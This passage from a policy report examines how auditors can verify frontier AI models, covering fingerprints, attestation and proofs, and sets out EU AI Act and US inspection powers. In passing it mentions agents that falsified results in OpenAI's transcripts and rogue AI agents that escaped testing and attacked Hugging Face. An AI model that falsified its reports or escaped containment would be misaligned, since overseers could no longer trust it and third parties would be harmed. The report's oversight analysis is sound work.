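An auditor without a cryptographic proof can compare the audited weights with the public service by sending both the same prompts. Some methods also compare a compact record of the model's activations, called an activation fingerprint. Song argues that fingerprints and repeat runs work well only if the checker has the weights, the full prompt (including any hidden instructions) and the random seed used to choose the words. Customers never have these, but an auditor working inside the company could ask for all three. The developer could still recognise the auditor's account and route its requests to the audited model. If only 1 per cent of requests went to a different model, an auditor who sent 100 would have a 37 per cent chance of never reaching it.

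Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what it is running, can make the same link if the company serves its customers from enclaves. It adds far less delay than a proof and works with the normal model. Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, two widely used AI chips.

The table compares the main ways to address the identity problem.

| Method | What it links | What the auditor needs | Main gap |
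|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment in advance | A file today and the same file earlier | The file and its random number | The developer may never have used the file |
| Proof of training | Data and weights | The commitments and proofs | Too slow for frontier models |
| Re-running segments | Data and weights | The data, weights, code and similar hardware | Small additions and reinforcement learning |
| Proof of an answer | Weights and one answer | The commitment, prompt, answer and proof | Applies to a whole-number version of the model |
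| Fingerprints | Weights and sampled answers | The weights, full prompt and random seed | Rare or targeted substitutions |
| Attestation | Software, weights and answers | A signed report from the chip | Trust in the chip's maker |

No method covers both links for a frontier model. A developer could combine attestation for its public service with re-running for its early training, but an auditor would still have little evidence about the data used in reinforcement learning.

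### Questions fixed in advance

Even a perfect proof covers only the question that was asked. ZKAudit can in principle compute any function of the data and weights, including one that outputs the whole training set, but a developer would refuse to run that one. The questions a developer is likely to accept have short, predictable answers. For example, a proof that no training image resembles a photographer's work would not show whether the set also contained abusive images.

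No one could have requested a proof about the falsified results in OpenAI's transcripts before knowing that agents might falsify results. Liang and colleagues likewise warn that their certificate is evidence about one specific property, not a general guarantee that a model is safe.

A proof also covers only the weights, not the filters and instructions around them. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole system from one part an abstraction error. An auditor with a valid proof for every answer could still make this error, and do so more confidently than without the proofs.

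Proofs and commitments are more useful as a supplement to on-site auditors than as a replacement for them. Auditors can investigate unexpected findings in a company's records, and a commitment made before their visit would show whether the developer had changed the files since. Developers could start making commitments now, because FlashProve's commitment took only about 39 minutes to compute for a model with 400 billion weights and covers roughly 16 million requests.

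## What the law lets inspectors demand in Europe and the United States

A developer can refuse to publish commitments, run an auditor's queries or admit evaluators unless a law or a court requires it to. American courts have made OpenAI open its training data, but only to the people suing it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets officials inspect AI companies without a lawsuit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. The United States has state laws, an executive order and a signed accord, but no federal law written to make developers open their systems to inspectors.

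### Different powers for models and systems

The AI Act treats a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-5.6, separately from the AI systems that companies build with it, such as chatbots. It has further rules for high-risk systems, including some used in policing and border control. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models and some of the systems, and national authorities supervise most of the rest.

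| | General-purpose models | A developer's own AI systems | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | Articles 91 and 92 | Article 75a | Article 74 |
| Material | Documents, source code, weights, the computers that host the model | Books, data and other records | Documentation, training and test data; source code as a last resort |
| Place | The Commission specifies the means of access; no right of entry | Remotely, or at business premises in the EU | Remotely where appropriate, or on site under general product law |
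| Copies | No mention of copying weights | Officials may copy records | Not mentioned in Article 74 |
| Start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Most high-risk rules apply from December 2027 |

### Access to a model and its weights

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if this information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers.

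According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, but gives no further detail. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, specifies that the Commission can request access to the weights and the computers that host the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can also request every level of access that the developer's employees have. These terms are at least as broad as those METR has at Anthropic,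 and a company that refuses them risks a fine.

The list of what inspectors may access does not mention training data or logs of past conversations, but it isn't exhaustive. The Commission could also request such records under Article 91 if it needed them to assess compliance.

The regulation mentions access to weights but not a copy of them, and it gives officials no right to enter an office or data centre. A developer could therefore offer to run the Commission's programs next to the weights and return the results, as RAND's proposals for protected weights would allow. But the Commission can set a minimum speed for the connection, and the developer must not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation.

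These rules would help with the low request limits that evaluators have complained about. They could also conflict with a limit on outgoing data that makes it impractical to export activations in bulk. The Commission would then have to either accept an analysis on the developer's machines or insist on a faster connection, which would put the weights at some risk. The regulation does not specify whether the Commission's access or the security of the weights takes priority.

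The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which protects their unpublished tests. But developers also use logs to notice intruders. If someone stole an evaluator's credentials, the developer might find it harder to trace what the thief did. The regulation limits this power to what is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, so a developer could argue for keeping security records that do not reveal the tests.

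### Who inspects, and what they must keep secret

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. They must be independent of AI developers, and the Commission has to consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, as well as contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, the groups with the most experience of in-place audits, all have recent arrangements with OpenAI or Anthropic. These arrangements do not automatically disqualify them, but may make it harder for them to qualify.

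A developer can object in writing to an expert's appointment, but it has no veto of the kind OpenAI holds over Transluce's embedded team.

Experts must protect confidential information and maintain security procedures throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess those procedures beforehand and can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. EU treaty law also binds experts to professional secrecy, even after their work ends. Recital 167, in the Act's introductory text, extends the general duty of confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the Act and specifically mentions intellectual property and trade secrets.

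If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company justify each confidentiality claim. The company may have to supply a redacted version and a short description of each item removed. If it doesn't, the Commission can treat the information as non-confidential. The Commission can also disclose information over a company's objection if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure and gives at least a week's notice.

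Anthropic's agreement with METR let the company redact any non-public information from METR's report, whereas under the EU rules a public official decides what stays secret. But the regulation does not require the Commission to publish a full evaluation, so the public could still learn less from a compulsory inspection than from a voluntary one.

An accused company also has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from its competitors. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can read unredacted documents under strict terms, sometimes only at the Commission's premises. The company's own staff receive redacted versions. The Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts if disclosure would do more harm than good.

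### Entering offices and copying records

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU published on 24 July 2026, gave the AI Office a power of entry, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The power began to apply on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

It applies to AI systems, not to models as such. Article 75 puts the AI Office in charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

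Under Article 75a, officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, and question its staff. They can seal rooms during the inspection and ask for police help if the company obstructs them. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary.

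Article 75a is the closest EU law comes to letting AI inspectors take a copy of a model's weights. It lets them copy "books, data and other records", which might include weights or logs on a European server. But it does not mention weights, and a company would probably argue that copying them was excessive when officials could examine them in place. Officials must also limit themselves to material relevant to checking the AI system.

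The restriction to premises in the EU matters more in practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic have held their on-site audits in San Francisco, where officials cannot use this power. They can still inspect remotely and order a company to keep data it might otherwise delete. Such an order could preserve logs for an investigation, as a New York judge's order did for the copyright lawsuits.

### Remote access to training data

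Article 74 gives the authorities that supervise high-risk systems full access to the data used to train and test them. Where appropriate, the authorities can access the data remotely, such as through an API, subject to security safeguards. An authority could use the methods that EleutherAI and OpenMined demonstrated, but the owner could not refuse a query merely because it was inconvenient, as it could with OpenMined's system.

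Authorities can see source code only if they need it to check a system's compliance, and only after tests based on the company's data and documents have failed to show whether it complies. They can access the datasets without trying such tests first, but must limit that access to what they need.

For now this power has little practical effect. The Commission press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will not apply until 2 August 2028.

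A national authority investigating a high-risk system may also need information about the general-purpose model behind it. If the developer won't supply that information, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must within 30 days pass on what it considers relevant. The request does not give the authority the same access to the model that the AI Office has.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

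The EU also has a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to help show that they comply with the Act. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes, the code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The European Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

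The developer arranges these outside evaluations, but the Commission appoints the experts for an evaluation under Article 92. Most outside evaluations still do not cover a company's live internal systems, so signing the code does not guarantee a deep audit. If the Commission thinks an outside evaluation was too shallow, it can ask for the records and then conduct its own evaluation.

### Months of talks over Claude Mythos

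The Commission could do little to inspect a model before its powers began, as its attempt to see Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted access because of its hacking ability. About 40 partner organisations and Britain's AI Security Institute received it, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*, a Lithuanian news report, but no EU body did.

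By early May, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without obtaining access to its Mythos model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, did not answer directly. On 7 May, the Commission signalled that it could demand such access once its new powers began in August, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026).

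Anthropic proposed in late May that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could use its Mythos model. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of further argument over the type and scope of access. Diena.lt reports that the two sides still had to settle what Anthropic would be able to see of EU systems through Mythos. An agency that uses a model to look for flaws in its own software may reveal those flaws to the company running the model.

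The White House then restricted foreign access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and later eased the restrictions. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had released it to selected partners three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

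The agreement is weak evidence that Article 92 works. It came less than six weeks after the enforcement powers began, so the threat of compulsion may have helped. But the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and access went to a cybersecurity agency, not to the office that enforces the AI Act.

Article 92 may not resolve conflicts between EU and American law. If the United States again banned foreign access to a model, an American developer could face EU fines for refusing the Commission access and American penalties for granting it. Inspecting the model on the developer's own computers would not necessarily avoid the conflict, because the ban could apply wherever the weights were.

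### The first formal requests

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before making them public. At the end of July, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office. The office monitors companies from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

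The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq describes two groups:

- Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models.
- More than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data were told to supply them and explain how they comply with copyright rules.

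A copyright holder can learn from a summary which sources a company says it used, but no one can use the summary to search the data for a particular article or a poisoned document. It is therefore much weaker evidence than what the newspapers obtained from OpenAI in court.

In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests, and that the Commission was investigating both over the hacking incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents that the AI Office judged insufficient.

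Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they do if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

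The answer could determine whether officials can examine the most revealing records. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have no power to demand those agents' transcripts, and outsiders would again need OpenAI's permission. If the official is right, its power would begin only after a model had escaped, too late to inspect the safeguards meant to contain it.

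The requests use the Commission's mildest formal power. If it then evaluates a model and finds a serious systemic risk, it can ask the developer for safeguards under Article 93, which also covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling models. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows temporary measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market.

### American laws, bills and promises

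American rules rely more on disclosure and auditors the developers hire. The table separates what is law from what is proposed or voluntary.

| Instrument | Status | What it provides for | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State law, passed in 2025 | Developers disclose how they manage risks, and government bodies can verify their claims | Yes |
| Illinois' SB 315 | State law | A yearly independent audit of compliance | Yes |
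| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Bill in Congress | Disclosure, independent audits and security tests | Only if passed |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in Congress | The Commerce Department tells Congress about serious incidents reported to it | Only if passed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed in June 2026 | Government access to models for up to 30 days before release | No |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal checks, an outside auditor and oversight by the board | No |

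California trusts companies to design their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence and lets the government check it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, argues that this produces evidence for later laws without fixing technical rules too early. But California's SB 53 does not require an independent audit of the developer's systems. The report says the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

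Illinois law requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They must also publish a framework that explains how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and test their safeguards.

Under this law, the auditor checks compliance, which is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. If a company promised to monitor all its internal agents, for example, an auditor might need logs to see whether it did, but could check a vaguer promise from documents alone. The developer hires the auditor, so the law does not remove the conflict of interest that critics see in voluntary assessments.

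### Early access without a power to compel

Executive Order 14409 directs a group led by the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, to design a framework for giving the government access to review AI models before their public release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, explains that companies take part voluntarily because an executive order cannot require them to hand over models unless a law authorizes it. The government could try to compel them through the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry.

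The White House has said it will keep the framework secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers use an API, visit the developer or receive the weights, or what protects the material they see. De Mooy accepts that some tests must be classified, but wants the government to publish which abilities trigger a review, how long a review can last and how a developer can appeal. She points to export controls, whose thresholds have long been public even though officials keep their assessment methods secret.

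Companies may feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. De Mooy thinks they probably expect resisting to hurt them more than cooperating. In the eight weeks after the order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and it reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of AI models.

The American reviews could catch a dangerous model earlier than the EU's evaluations, but developers have no clear legal duty to cooperate and the public may never see the results. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make some outside checks compulsory. It uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations, ten times that of the EU's AI Act. De Mooy warns that such thresholds can miss models that gain new abilities from fine-tuning, which uses much less computing power.

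### The White House accord

President Trump signed a one-page accord on AI safety on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
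3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls, the monitoring and the methods for detecting problems.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the auditors' reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord does not set qualifications for auditors, define independence or specify how auditors should carry out the tests. It also does not require companies to publish the reports. A company could satisfy it by giving an auditor full access to its logs, or by answering questions about its procedures and sharing little else.

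The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. According to the National Law Review, compulsory independent audits could be a middle way between self-regulation and detailed technical rules, which may quickly become outdated. American law already provides for on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. To extend on-site inspection to frontier AI, Congress would have to decide who appoints the inspectors, whether they can examine weights and logs, and how much of their findings a company can keep secret.
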